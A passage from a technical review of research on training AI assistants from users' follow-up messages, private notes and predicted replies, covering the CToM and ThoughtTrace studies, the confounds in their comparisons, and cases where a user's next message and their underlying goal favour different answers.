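Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, developed a variant that also learns from simulated reactions but leaves satisfactory answers unchanged. They use "persona" to mean a style of answering, such as warm or concise, not a summary of the user. Each style has its own adapter on a shared model. A small classifier, the router, picks the adapters based on the user's request or the conversation so far.

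In the main conversational experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acted as a tutor. A larger model played students, some of whom preferred direct explanations while others wanted to be asked questions. After each tutor turn, a frozen copy of the original Llama received a description of the intended style and the student's next reply, then gave target probabilities for the tokens the tutor had just written. Because the description already specified the style, the student's reply only had to show where that turn fell short.

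A gate then set the loss for a turn to zero if a judge model rated the student as satisfied and no further check found a problem. The gate skipped about half of the explaining tutor's turns and 60–68% of the questioning tutor's.

Gating helped in some settings. In a separate single-turn experiment, where written critiques replaced the students' reactions, the gated version had a win rate of 61% against an ungated one (ties count as half a win throughout). The win rate was 55% for the questioning tutor and 50%, or no difference, for the explaining tutor. Gating selects which answers the model learns from, but it also shrinks the loss, because skipped answers still count in the average that defines it. The comparison can't fully separate these two effects.

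Shen and colleagues included the kind of control that Kleine Buening and colleagues lacked. They trained tutors with the style description but without the student's reaction. The full method had a win rate of 56.2% against these tutors, so the reactions contributed something beyond the description. They also trained tutors to copy complete answers that the teacher had written after seeing the reaction, which is close to rewriting. The full method's win rate against those tutors was only 51.8%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. On this evidence, matching a hindsight version token by token is about as good as training on its rewrites.

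Those verdicts came from a language-model judge. In a small blind study, three volunteers compared the method with simply prompting the model to use the style chosen by the same router. By majority vote, the trained model won 43 single-turn comparisons, lost 31 and tied 22. In tutoring, it won 47, lost 35 and tied 18. Both results favor the trained model, as the judge's verdicts did, but the margins are small enough to be due to chance.

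### Predicting the reply before showing the answer

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (CToM), put the prediction objective to work inside an assistant. For each answer, the assistant goes through a hidden loop:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It predicts the user's reply, writing in the user's voice.
3. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times.
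4. It shows the user the final draft.

The test for dissatisfaction is a crude, fixed set of rules that looks for a question mark or for words and phrases such as "wrong", "still" and "could you". On simulated maths replies, these rules flagged 95.6% of replies to incorrect answers and 19.6% of replies to correct ones. They don't check the answer itself, so whether the assistant revises depends entirely on what it expects the user to write. Instead of drafting, the assistant can ask a clarifying question or submit the last draft it showed as final.

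To improve the predictions, Zeng and colleagues train the model on the user's actual reply. For a single draft the loss is:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{|u|}\,\log \pi_\theta(u \mid c)$$

Here $u$ is the reply, $|u|$ is its length in tokens, and $c$ is the context the model predicted from, which includes the conversation, any earlier hidden drafts and predictions, and the current draft. Dividing by $|u|$ stops long replies from dominating. If the reply is the single token "ok", the loss is about 1.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 if the model gave it a probability of 0.8.

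Users reply only to the draft they see, so the discarded drafts have no reply to train on. Zeng and colleagues therefore ask the simulated user, after the conversation has ended, how it would have replied to each discarded draft. These *counterfactual replies* serve only as training targets. They are easy to get from a simulator, but a human would have to read and answer every discarded draft.

The prediction loss is only one part of CToM's training. The main part rewards the assistant for succeeding at the task and subtracts a small penalty for the user's effort, measured by the number and length of messages. CToM optimises this reward with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs each task several times and reinforces the conversations that score above the group's average. Because CToM combines the two parts, its results don't show what training on next messages alone would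 achieve.

Zeng and colleagues also limit how much prediction can influence the model. A reply provides a training signal for every token, whereas the task reward is a single number for a whole conversation, so prediction could easily dominate training. At each update, they cap the gradient from prediction (its push on the weights) at half the size of the gradient from GRPO. If the GRPO gradient has size 1 and the prediction gradient has size 4, they scale the prediction gradient down to 0.5. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) similarly keeps verified task completion as the main objective, while using the next user turn as evidence about which part of a conversation helped.

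### How much prediction contributes

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths, Python programming and document writing, with Qwen3-32B acting as the user. Before this training, the model solved 69.1% of the maths problems. It solved 74.1% after training with ordinary GRPO and 79.6% after training with CToM.

These figures measure success in conversation, not unaided problem-solving. The simulated user had the correct answer, could point to a wrong step without revealing the solution, and let the assistant try again for up to four turns. The 74.1% baseline had the same total token budget but lacked the hidden loop and wrote one visible answer at a time. A better way to measure the effect of prediction training itself is to compare against versions that use the same loop but drop one part of the training.

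| Training | Maths score | Coding score | Writing score | User replies, maths | User replies, coding | User replies, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 2.24 | 2.57 | 3.89 |
| Without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 5.00 |
| Without the prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 4.69 |
| Task reward only | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 | 2.42 | 3.29 | 4.79 |

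(The coding score is the percentage of unit tests passed, and the writing score measures word overlap with a reference document.)

Without the prediction loss, CToM still scored 77.8% in maths and kept about two-thirds of its advantage over ordinary GRPO. That part of the advantage presumably came from the loop and its prompts. The other 1.8 points are about one standard error. Prediction had a larger effect without the effort penalty, raising the maths score from 77.2% to 82.2%. It probably does help, since it improved the score in all six available comparisons, but each variant seems to have had only one training run.

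Adding the prediction loss also saved users some work. With the effort penalty in place, it reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, with almost no change in maths. These counts exclude conversations that ended before the user replied.

The predictions themselves improved, as one would hope. Word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14.0 to 43.8 in coding and from 10.5 to 35.8 in writing, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the prediction loss, it ended at 12.8 and 15.8. The maths gain was smaller, from 11.9 to 19.7, and partly came from the model no longer leaving predictions blank. All of this concerns a simulated user with fixed instructions, and Zeng and colleagues name a study with human users as the most important next step. (Jin and colleagues have tested frontier models on predicting the messages of real ThoughtTrace users.)

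Clarifying questions made up none of the trained assistant's actions in maths, 2.9% in coding and 32.7% in writing. When the researchers added a training bonus that kept questions frequent, the score fell in all three domains, most sharply in maths, from 79.6% to 72.6%. Maths problems are already complete, so there is little to ask. In coding, the user holds back part of the specification, but showing a draft and waiting for objections worked better than asking more often.

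### Combining matching and prediction

In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on both objectives and then removed each in turn. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, used tools to handle customer-service requests. For each action, it learned to predict the resulting feedback and to match a hindsight version of itself that had received that feedback. Training used no task reward, so the experiment separates the two objectives more cleanly than CToM does.

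| Training | Customer-service tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| Prediction only | 20.1% |
| Matching only | 29.4% |
| Both | 38.7% |

Training on both matching and prediction improved the agent by 11.5 points, while matching alone improved it by about two and prediction alone made it worse. Guo and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested the hindsight version directly, with the feedback in its prompt. It completed 30.1% of tasks after training on matching alone and 46.7% after training on both. A model that has learned how its environment responds seems to make better use of those responses, which makes it a better teacher.

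The result for prediction alone may simply reflect poor training, because that version was hardly better at predicting than the untrained model (37% accuracy, against 32% before training and 73% with both objectives). On a second benchmark, which involves writing code to operate apps, its prediction accuracy fell from 11% to 9% and its task completion from 16.7% to 5.5%.

The feedback in these experiments also included tool outputs and the results of running code. These are presumably more regular than what people type, so the combination may help less when the next message comes from a real user.

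## Rewriting answers from the reasons and reactions users report

A developer who trains on follow-up messages has to guess what the user thought of the previous answer. Users' private notes in ThoughtTrace, the source of the Brazil and gym examples, remove some of the guesswork. Jin and colleagues rewrote answers that users had complained about in their notes and trained a small model on the results, which scored higher than models trained on answers rewritten using follow-up messages. This is the most direct comparison yet of the two kinds of feedback, but the training sets also differed in size and in which answers they included, which could explain some or all of the gap.

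### Collecting the notes

The 1,058 participants began with a tutorial and a short quiz, then had ten minutes for each of two tasks. They chose the tasks themselves, with an on-screen suggestion to pick something from daily life, such as a plan, a decision or a subject to learn. Buttons let them add a reason to each of their own messages and a reaction to each answer. Each participant talked to one of 20 models, ranging from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to much smaller open-weight models, without knowing which one.

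The dataset contains 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jin and colleagues give slightly larger totals of 2,206 conversations and 10,556 notes. The median conversation has eight messages, or about four exchanges, compared with one exchange in WildChat. About three-quarters of the notes are between 4 and 20 tokens long.

After each task, participants also described what they had done and what they expected from the chatbot. These descriptions are the closest thing in the dataset to stated goals, but the training experiment doesn't use them.

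The instructions probably influenced what people wrote. In the tutorial, the researchers asked participants to explain where and why an answer satisfied or dissatisfied them, and said they would evaluate the quality of the notes. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after the ten minutes had run out, so a reaction may have been written several messages after the answer it describes.

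### What people wrote

GPT-5.4 sorted the notes into seven types of reason and five types of reaction.

| Type of reason | Share | What the user explains |
|---|---|---|
| Task motivation and goal | 36.9% | The need behind the request, such as an exam to prepare for |
| Task continuation | 21.4% | A wish to refine or go deeper into the current task |
| Context and constraints | 13.1% | Circumstances, preferences or limits that affect the answer |
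| Content expectation | 11.5% | What the answer should contain |
| Style expectation | 5.0% | How the answer should look or sound |
| Change of task, or social and other | 12.1% (two types together) | A new direction, a greeting or a thank-you |

| Type of reaction | Share | What the user thought |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit affirmation | 72.2% | The answer fully met expectations |
| Content relevance | 11.9% | Something was missing or irrelevant |
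| Presentation style | 6.4% | The tone, wording or structure was wrong |
| Scope fit | 6.1% | The answer was too long, too detailed or too broad |
| Partial satisfaction | 3.4% | Good, apart from a small change |

Complaints about content, presentation and scope made up 24.4% of reactions. They were more common early in conversations, and the share of affirmations rose from 67% early on to 79% at the end. Reactions also varied by model, with affirmations ranging from about 55% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to more than 80% for Google's Gemma 4 26B. Gpt-oss-120b also drew the highest share of complaints about scope. Only 30 to 36 people used each of the less common models, so small differences between models mean little.

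Even users who had just complained in a note about content, style or scope usually then extended the task instead of asking for a correction. GPT-5.4's labels may overstate this pattern somewhat, because the model compared each message with the user's previous one without access to the answer in between. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a developer who searches transcripts for unhappy users will miss many of them.

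### How much the notes add

Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score how much of each note the user's own message conveyed, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Notes giving reasons averaged 3.22 when compared with the message they explained, and notes giving reactions averaged 2.00 when compared with the user's next message. A score of 3 means the message conveys part of the note but not its core, and a score of 2 means the connection is only vague or incidental.

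The score for reactions is low partly because most reactions are praise, which people seldom type before asking for the next thing. Missing praise matters little to a developer who wants to fix bad answers. How well follow-ups convey complaints matters more for rewriting, but the average of 2.00 combines complaints with praise.

To test whether a capable model could still work out what the user had left unsaid, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer each note from the conversation, in a single sentence. For reactions, the models also received the user's next message if there was one. A different model rated how closely each guess matched the real note, again from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. Jin and colleagues conclude in their slides that inference is no substitute for asking users.

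Some of the low scores reflect real misunderstandings. A learner had asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, and then wrote, "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 took this as asking whether the licence test covers the switches. In the note, the user was worried about getting arrested and staying safe while learning alone, which an answer about the test would not have addressed.

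In other cases, the guess didn't match the user's note but was probably right about what the user wanted. A student struggling to manage their time added that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. The guess scored 1 out of 5 because the student had explained in the note that they raised the problem at that point because they felt close to a solution and had just remembered another obstacle. Advice based on that guess would still have been useful.

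Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaFactor*, got better results when inferring users' reasons. They had a larger Qwen3.5 model infer the reason behind a user's message in 1,000 ThoughtTrace conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the guesses. The average score was 3.65, and 60.9% of the guesses scored 4 or 5, meaning they captured the core of the user's note. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.93, because the model, prompt and judge were all different. The prompt also let the model list several reasons with explanations, which gave it more chances to include the right one. Still, the result suggests that models can recover more of users' reasons than the original test implied. Su and colleagues didn't test reactions, which were harder to guess in the original study and which Jin and colleagues used for training.

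### Predicting the next message with the notes

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the notes help a model predict what a user will type next. The same three models made each prediction twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's notes added. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for how close it came to the real message. The notes raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 21.3 to 35.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini gained 6.0 and 6.8 points.

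In one success, a user planning a trip to Paris asked what to do there. The assistant produced a five-day itinerary of roughly 1,500 words, with extra sections on transport, food and etiquette. In a note, the user called the answer almost overwhelming and said they wanted a few options, with more detail only on request. The user then asked for the top three things to do and "a more quick answer". Given only the conversation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted that the user would supply details such as trip length and interests, and Claude predicted a question about when to go and for how long. Given the note as well, all three predicted a request for a shorter list.

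The notes can also mislead a model that is predicting the user's next message. A beginner who wanted to learn the piano liked the assistant's realism about how long it would take, but wrote that there were too many bullet points. In the next message, the beginner accepted the timeline and asked the assistant to focus on jazz and classical music, without mentioning formatting. All three models predicted this message less well with the notes than without them, and Gemini predicted a request for ordinary paragraphs. The complaint about bullet points could still help a developer rewrite the answer, because the user never told the assistant about it.

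The nine-point gain probably overstates the value of a typical note. Jin and colleagues included only examples whose notes another model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for how much they revealed beyond the conversation. Participants could also write notes whenever they liked, which could have inflated the result, since some may have recorded a reaction after sending the message that the models were trying to predict. The dataset timestamps every note, so researchers could check how often this happened.

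Even with the notes, 30.6 is a low score. On this scale, 25 means minimal overlap and 50 means the prediction captures part of the real message but not its core.

### From a note to a preference pair

Jin and colleagues turned users' complaints into preference pairs for the training experiment. The Paris conversation is an example, although they don't say whether it was in the training set.

1. They kept conversations with between 2 and 20 turns.
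2. They collected the reactions that GPT-5.4 had labelled as complaints about content, presentation or scope. The Paris user's note would presumably count as a complaint about scope.
3. They discarded notes of fewer than six words, which give a rewriter too little to work with.
4. They cut off each conversation just before the answer that had drawn the complaint. What remains is the prompt for training, and in this case it ends with the user asking what to do in Paris.
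5. GPT-5.4 received this prompt, the original answer, the type of complaint and the user's note, and wrote a revised answer that dealt with the complaint. For Paris, that would probably be a short list of activities with an offer to expand on any of them.
6. They stored the revised answer as the better one and the original as the worse one.

The comparison set differed in how unsatisfactory answers were found and what GPT-5.4 was given to rewrite them. GPT-5.4 read each answer and the user's follow-up, then classified the user as satisfied or dissatisfied. If the user seemed dissatisfied, GPT-5.4 used the follow-up to rewrite the answer so that the user wouldn't have needed to push back. The Paris user's follow-up asked for the top three things, so this rewrite would probably list exactly three.

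The two Paris rewrites would be very similar because this user complained openly. The gym user was annoyed by the nutrition advice but never told the assistant, so GPT-5.4 might well have classified that user as satisfied, in which case the workout answer would not have entered the comparison set.

Jin and colleagues made 1,000 pairs from the notes on 1,985 conversations and 450 from the follow-ups in the same conversations. They made another 1,000 pairs from follow-ups in 4,669 WildChat conversations. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on each set.

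The evaluation used Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. The style-controlled score adjusts for features such as length and formatting, which can sway a judge regardless of content.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Pairs | Win rate | Style-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| Follow-ups in WildChat | 1,000 | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Follow-ups in ThoughtTrace | 450 | 44.0% | 43.6% |
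| Reactions in ThoughtTrace | 1,000 | 47.9% | 48.1% |

The model trained on reactions beat the one trained on ThoughtTrace follow-ups by 3.9 points before style control and 4.5 points after it, so longer or more heavily formatted answers are unlikely to explain its lead. Jin and colleagues conclude that the notes contain more information about what was wrong and how to fix it than users' messages do.

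### Why the scores rose

Using follow-up messages from the same conversations raised the style-controlled score by 21.1 points over the untrained model, and using reactions raised it by 25.6, so about four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on the notes.

Part of the shared gain may have come from learning to write like GPT-5.4, which wrote the better answer in every pair. The original answers in ThoughtTrace came from 20 models, and only about 14% of the messages are from conversations with GPT-5.4. Most pairs therefore taught Qwen to prefer GPT-5.4's writing to another model's, whatever the user had complained about. The experiment also had no control in which GPT-5.4 rewrote the answers without feedback. In RLHI, that kind of control produced most of the improvement.

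The choice of judge is also a concern, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI and a judge may favour writing that resembles its own. When Jin and colleagues tested how well models guess notes, they guarded against this by having models from other companies score GPT-5.4's guesses, but they took no similar precaution here.

These problems affect all three trained models, so they mainly cast doubt on the size of the overall gain. One problem specific to the 4.5-point gap between reactions and follow-ups is that the reactions model was trained on 1,000 pairs and the follow-ups model on 450. With a batch size of 64 and a tenth of the data held back for validation, each pass through the data updates the weights about 14 times for the reactions model and about 6 times for the follow-ups model. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes, stopping early based on validation results, so the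 reactions model may have had more than twice as much training.

The WildChat result counts against the simplest version of this objection, since 1,000 pairs from WildChat did worse than 450 from ThoughtTrace. But the WildChat pairs came from different users and requests, and the original answers came from older models. We can't tell from this comparison how well Qwen would have done with another 550 pairs based on ThoughtTrace follow-ups.

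Jin and colleagues left the sets unequal so that both would draw on the same conversations. That is reasonable for measuring how much a developer can get out of a fixed set of annotated conversations, because one benefit of the notes is that they help find more unsatisfactory answers. But notes exist only where somebody has asked users to write them, while a developer who relies on follow-ups isn't limited to a fixed set. WildChat contains more than a million conversations, and the experiment used fewer than 5,000.

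If the question is instead whether notes lead to better rewrites than follow-ups do, the size difference and the choice of answers are serious confounds. The notes determined both which answers GPT-5.4 rewrote and what guidance it received. The trained model might have improved because the guidance was better, or because users' complaints identified worse answers than GPT-5.4 could find by reading follow-ups. The rewriting prompts also differed slightly. With a note, GPT-5.4 received a category and description of the complaint, while with a follow-up it had to infer the complaint.

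It is also hard to say how much of the 4.5 points is noise, because Jin and colleagues report one score for each model, with no margin of error or repeated training runs.

Arena-Hard involves no particular user, so learning from a purely personal complaint can raise the score only if the judge happens to share that user's taste. The result is therefore some evidence that users' private complaints point to common faults, such as padding an answer or leaving out something relevant. It is not much evidence of whether the trained model would serve the ThoughtTrace participants better. Jin and colleagues could have tested that more directly by generating new answers for conversations kept out of training and judging them against those users' notes.

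The experiment also doesn't compare stated goals with next messages, because it used only reactions. Like a follow-up, a reaction comes after the answer, and it is often more about the answer's faults than the user's purpose. The Paris user's reaction, for example, doesn't mention why they were going to Paris. Nearly 37% of reasons concern the user's motivation or goal, but none were used in the rewrites. Jin and colleagues suggest adding reasons as a next step.

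### A fairer comparison

A cleaner experiment would start with answers that have both a reaction and a follow-up, and give the rewriter different information about the same answers:

- no feedback
- the user's follow-up
- the user's reaction
- the user's reason for making the request
- the user's description of the task and what they expected
- a reaction taken from an unrelated conversation

Every answer would then yield one pair for each kind of feedback, with the same prompt and the same worse answer. The unrelated reactions would show whether GPT-5.4 writes better answers simply because somebody has criticised the old ones. The rewriting instructions, filters and number of training updates should be the same for every kind of feedback. Ideally Qwen would do the rewriting itself, so that it couldn't improve by copying a stronger model.

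The results would still depend on which answers researchers chose. If they used only answers that drew complaints in the notes, many of the follow-ups would just continue the task and give GPT-5.4 little useful information. Using only answers with openly critical follow-ups would exclude the complaints that appear only in the notes, which are what make the notes valuable. Researchers could run the experiment with each set of answers and report the results separately.

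The original users would be the best judges, comparing the new answers without knowing which model wrote them. A language model that sees a user's reaction could judge in the user's place, but it would favour a model trained on reactions over one trained on follow-ups. Jin and colleagues have released the conversations, the notes and their code, so researchers could do everything except the user study now.

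Nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment. The closest follow-up is *MIMESIS*, in which researchers at Meta trained a simulated user on all 2,155 conversations and their notes. They first had GPT-5.6 search the conversations for behaviour that makes people hard to help. The most common kind was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned (285 cases, 40.7% of the total), followed by adding or tightening requirements after the assistant had made progress (13.4%). The researchers had listed unspoken standards among the behaviours to look for, which may have raised the count, but the result fits the low coverage scores.

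They then trained an agent with coaching based on the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages. The coaching raised the agent's average score across nine other simulated users from 29.5 to 31.1. Because the coach always received both, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The limits of asking people to explain themselves

People may tidy up their preferences when they know they will have to explain them, so Jin and colleagues treat the notes as "thoughts-as-reported" and do not claim to have captured thoughts as they occurred.

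Writing notes may also have changed the messages participants sent. A participant who had just written a complaint in a private box may have felt less need to send it to the assistant. The follow-ups in ThoughtTrace would then contain fewer complaints than ordinary follow-ups, and the comparison would understate how useful follow-ups are. Writing a complaint down could instead have made people more likely to send it. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the same chat interface without the note buttons.

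The tasks were also somewhat artificial, since participants chose them only because a study had told them to think of something. The tutorial used planning a trip as its example, and travel was one of the most common subjects, at 9.0%. The participants were disproportionately aged 18 to 34 and educated to at least undergraduate level, which Jin and colleagues say broadly matches frequent users of AI. All reported being fluent in English.

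A reaction also comes too early to show whether an answer achieved its purpose. The student with no time may have liked the proposed schedule and abandoned it within a week, and the traveller going to Brazil reacted before finding out what they had failed to pack. Training on reactions therefore teaches the model to give answers that people like when they read them.

Notes like these could also help someone build a system that takes advantage of people. A company that can tell when a user is anxious or easily overwhelmed could use this to sell them something. In the dataset's documentation, Jin and colleagues rule out trying to identify participants, building systems that exploit inferred mental states for manipulation or surveillance, and treating the notes as a complete record of what someone was thinking.

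They released no names, email addresses or other contact details, and kept only broad demographic information such as age range and country. The conversations may still contain identifying details, since people planning a trip or a week of work tend to describe their lives. The dataset's CC-BY-4.0 licence allows almost any reuse that credits the source, so following the restrictions is largely voluntary.

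## Where the next message and the user's goal call for different answers

Developers could learn everything they need from users' next messages if those messages always showed how well an answer had served the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues give some mathematical support for this idea by showing that, under idealised assumptions, their self-distillation method raises a hidden reward, the value the user actually places on each answer. But the result is weaker than it sounds, and one of the assumptions, taken literally, would make the method reinforce answers that users complain about.

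### The hidden-reward argument

The method scores an answer twice, with and without the follow-up in the prompt. Adding up the log-ratios of all the tokens gives one number for the whole answer. The proposition concerns the average of that number:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

- $x$, $y$ and $o$ are the conversation so far, the answer and the follow-up, as before.
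- $\mathbb{E}_o$ is the average over the follow-ups this user might send after this answer.
- $r(x,y)$ is the hidden reward. (It isn't the log-ratio $r(y)$ from the DPO loss.)
- $Z(x,y)$ is a normalising term, which comes from the first assumption below.

The first assumption is about the user. Each possible follow-up $o$ has a reward $r(x,y,o)$, and the user is exponentially more likely to send a message with a higher reward:

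$$p(o\mid x,y) = \frac{p(o\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)}{Z(x,y)}$$

Here $p(o\mid x)$ is the probability of the message when the answer is not known, and $Z(x,y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hidden reward of an answer, $r(x,y)$, is the average reward of the messages that follow it.

The second assumption is about the model. When it has the follow-up in its prompt, it supposedly updates by Bayes' rule, treating the message as a clue about which answer came before it:

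$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,o) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(o\mid x,y)}{p(o\mid x)}$$

By the second assumption, the log-ratio becomes $\log\,[p(o\mid x,y)/p(o\mid x)]$, which by the first assumption becomes $r(x,y,o) - \log Z(x,y)$. Averaging over follow-ups gives the proposition.

Raising $r - \log Z$ is not the same as raising $r$, because $Z$ also depends on the answer. Suppose one travel answer gives the right visa rule, another gives a wrong one, and the user can't tell which is right. The right answer increases $r$ by some amount $c$ whatever the user types next, but it also increases $\log Z$ by $c$, so $r - \log Z$ stays the same. The user would send the same messages after either answer, so those messages contain no information about which one was right.

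The subtraction leaves the KL divergence between the replies this answer gets and the replies that answers to the same request generally get. This measures how distinctive the replies to this answer are, so distinctive complaints raise it as much as distinctive praise does.

### When a complaint counts in an answer's favour

In an example with invented numbers, a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Users complain about the first 80% of the time and about the second 20% of the time, so they complain about half of all answers. When a complaint arrives, the model applies Bayes' rule.

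| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the complaint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of drawing a complaint | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the complaint | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Log-ratio | +0.47 | −0.92 |

A complaint is good evidence that the user got the first answer, so a literal Bayesian update on the complaint would raise that answer's probability. Training on these log-ratios would therefore reinforce the answer that people dislike.

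If no complaint arrives, the log-ratios swap. The first answer's average is therefore 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19, and the second's is also about 0.19. The quantity in the proposition can't distinguish the two answers, even though users complain about one four times as often.

The real method avoids this because its prompt tells the model to use the follow-up as guidance. A model that follows this instruction gives more probability to the answer that would address the complaint than to the one that probably led to it. If the guided model gave the first answer a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, the log-ratios would be −0.92 and +0.47, and training would correctly favor the second answer.

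So the method works in practice because the second assumption fails. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions clearly idealised and suggest reading the follow-up more loosely, as an observation that favours answers compatible with what the user has revealed. This is a fair description of what the model does, but it isn't the probability in the proof. The benchmark results are better support for the method than the proof is.

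The assumption about users is more accurate in one respect, since people do choose a message for what it will get them next. But that kind of reward measures the value of continuing the conversation. It reflects the quality of the last answer only if that quality changes what the user wants to type. In ThoughtTrace, the quality of the answer often didn't change this, because pleased and displeased users alike mostly went on with the task.

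### Four places where the two targets part

- **Silence.** A user who leaves may have got exactly what they needed, or may have given up. Either way there is no follow-up to learn from, as in at least half of WildChat conversations. The user's goal still exists and the answer either served it or didn't.
- **Polite thanks.** "Thank you" records that the user liked the look of an answer. Someone who thanks the assistant for the wrong visa rule will find out at the airport. Shown the thanks in advance, a model has no reason to change anything, and training may even make the wrong rule slightly more likely.
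- **A new step.** When a user moves on to the next task, as the gym user did by asking for a diet plan, training to match may push the new material into the old answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wanted the old answer for.
- **A goal that takes weeks.** A training plan for a marathon can look excellent in March and leave the runner injured in May. The message that would reveal this belongs to another conversation, if the user ever writes it.

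Better prediction doesn't solve any of these four cases. Even a perfect forecast of the next message would cover only what the user types, or that they type nothing, and in each case that leaves out what matters.

### A student with an exam

In the cases above, the next message has too little information about the goal. It can also point the wrong way.

Suppose a student tells the assistant that they have a statistics exam in three weeks and want to pass it unaided. That evening, with homework due at midnight, they paste in a question and ask for the full solution. The assistant could supply it, or it could give a hint and ask for the student's first step. These numbers are again invented:

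| | Full solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next message is a contented one | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of solving a similar question in the exam | 30% | 60% |

Every method based on the next message favours the solution here. After a hint, the student is likely to type "just give me the answer". Training the assistant to match that request would make the hint less likely. An assistant that predicts replies, like CToM, would predict this message and replace the hint with the solution before the student saw it. A developer who uses follow-ups to rewrite answers would label the solution as better than the hint.

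Training on the student's private reaction might be no better than training on their next message, because the student could well write that the hint was annoying. Only training on the student's stated goal might reward the hint.

Whether the hint scores higher than the solution depends on how much weight the developer gives the exam, a choice the developer can't settle from conversation logs. If the exam has a weight of $w$ and the next message has a weight of $1-w$, the solution scores $0.9 - 0.6w$ and the hint scores $0.4 + 0.2w$. The hint scores higher only when $w$ is above 0.625.

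The assistant could also work through a similar question with different numbers, or give the solution tonight and set a similar question for tomorrow. Someone rewriting the answer would probably find one of these options if they considered the user's goal, but would have no reason to look for one if they worked only from "just give me the answer".

### Performance with and without the assistant

The illustration assumes that the answer people want now can leave them worse prepared later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) collected evidence on this using board games. Participants solved an endgame puzzle with an AI assistant, then related puzzles alone. The researchers ran an exploratory study on Connect Four with 139 people and tried to replicate it on Othello with 111, plus 100 who never had an assistant.

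The researchers tried to keep the quality of the advice constant by giving the assistant, GPT-5.5, an image of the board and the participant's best next move. It was told to act as a coach but could reveal the move if a participant asked for it. Participants used the assistant in different ways, and a panel of three language models labelled each message, for example as thinking aloud ("I'm thinking c8, is that any good?") or as a request for the solution ("What should I do now?").

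In Othello, the two behaviours had opposite relationships with the two outcomes. The figures are rank correlations between how often a participant showed each behaviour and their final number of discs.

| Behaviour | Discs with the assistant | Discs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

As with the student, people who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). A developer who looked only at the assisted round would conclude that the assistant should give people moves more readily.

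One participant's first message was "Where?!" and the next four were all "now?". The conversation took 68 seconds. This person narrowly won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, then averaged 24 without the assistant. They strongly agreed that the assistant had matched their intent. Another participant asked about general principles, such as whether to prefer edge squares, and never requested a move. They lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, and then tied for the highest unassisted score in the study, with 36. They called the assistant "not helpful" and complained that it kept telling them to think about the opponent's options when they wanted the best move and a general strategy.

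If the aim was for them to play well alone, training on either person's feedback would have taught the assistant the wrong lesson. But Li and colleagues picked these conversations as extreme cases. Nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted to learn Othello, and some may only have wanted to finish the study.

The study also doesn't show that asking for solutions does any harm. The researchers didn't assign people to think aloud or to ask for moves, and those who thought aloud may have already been paying more attention to the board. Measures of skill taken before the assistant appeared didn't explain the pattern, but those measures were weak and barely predicted unassisted scores even among people who had no assistant. The group with the assistant did no worse alone than the group without one, averaging 0.25 more discs per game, a difference well within chance. Only the subgroup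 that thought aloud in at least 40% of its messages clearly differed, averaging 1.78 more discs than the group without AI, so the pattern looks like a benefit for those who reasoned with the assistant rather than a penalty for those who didn't.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Bastani and colleagues for a stronger claim about harm. Bastani and colleagues found that unrestricted access to a language model improved students' performance during practice but impaired it afterwards. An assistant designed to teach avoided much of this harm.

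Li and colleagues did establish one causal link, between what a message asks for and how assistants answer it, by rewriting real messages and rerunning them through four assistant models. Turning a message into a direct request for the next move led the assistants to give more direct answers, while turning it into a question about the previous move led them to describe the position more. A student who types "solve this" is therefore likely to get a solution from today's models, even before further training on follow-ups.

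### When the request and the goal conflict

Suppose the student sees the hint, remembers the exam perfectly well, and asks for the solution again.

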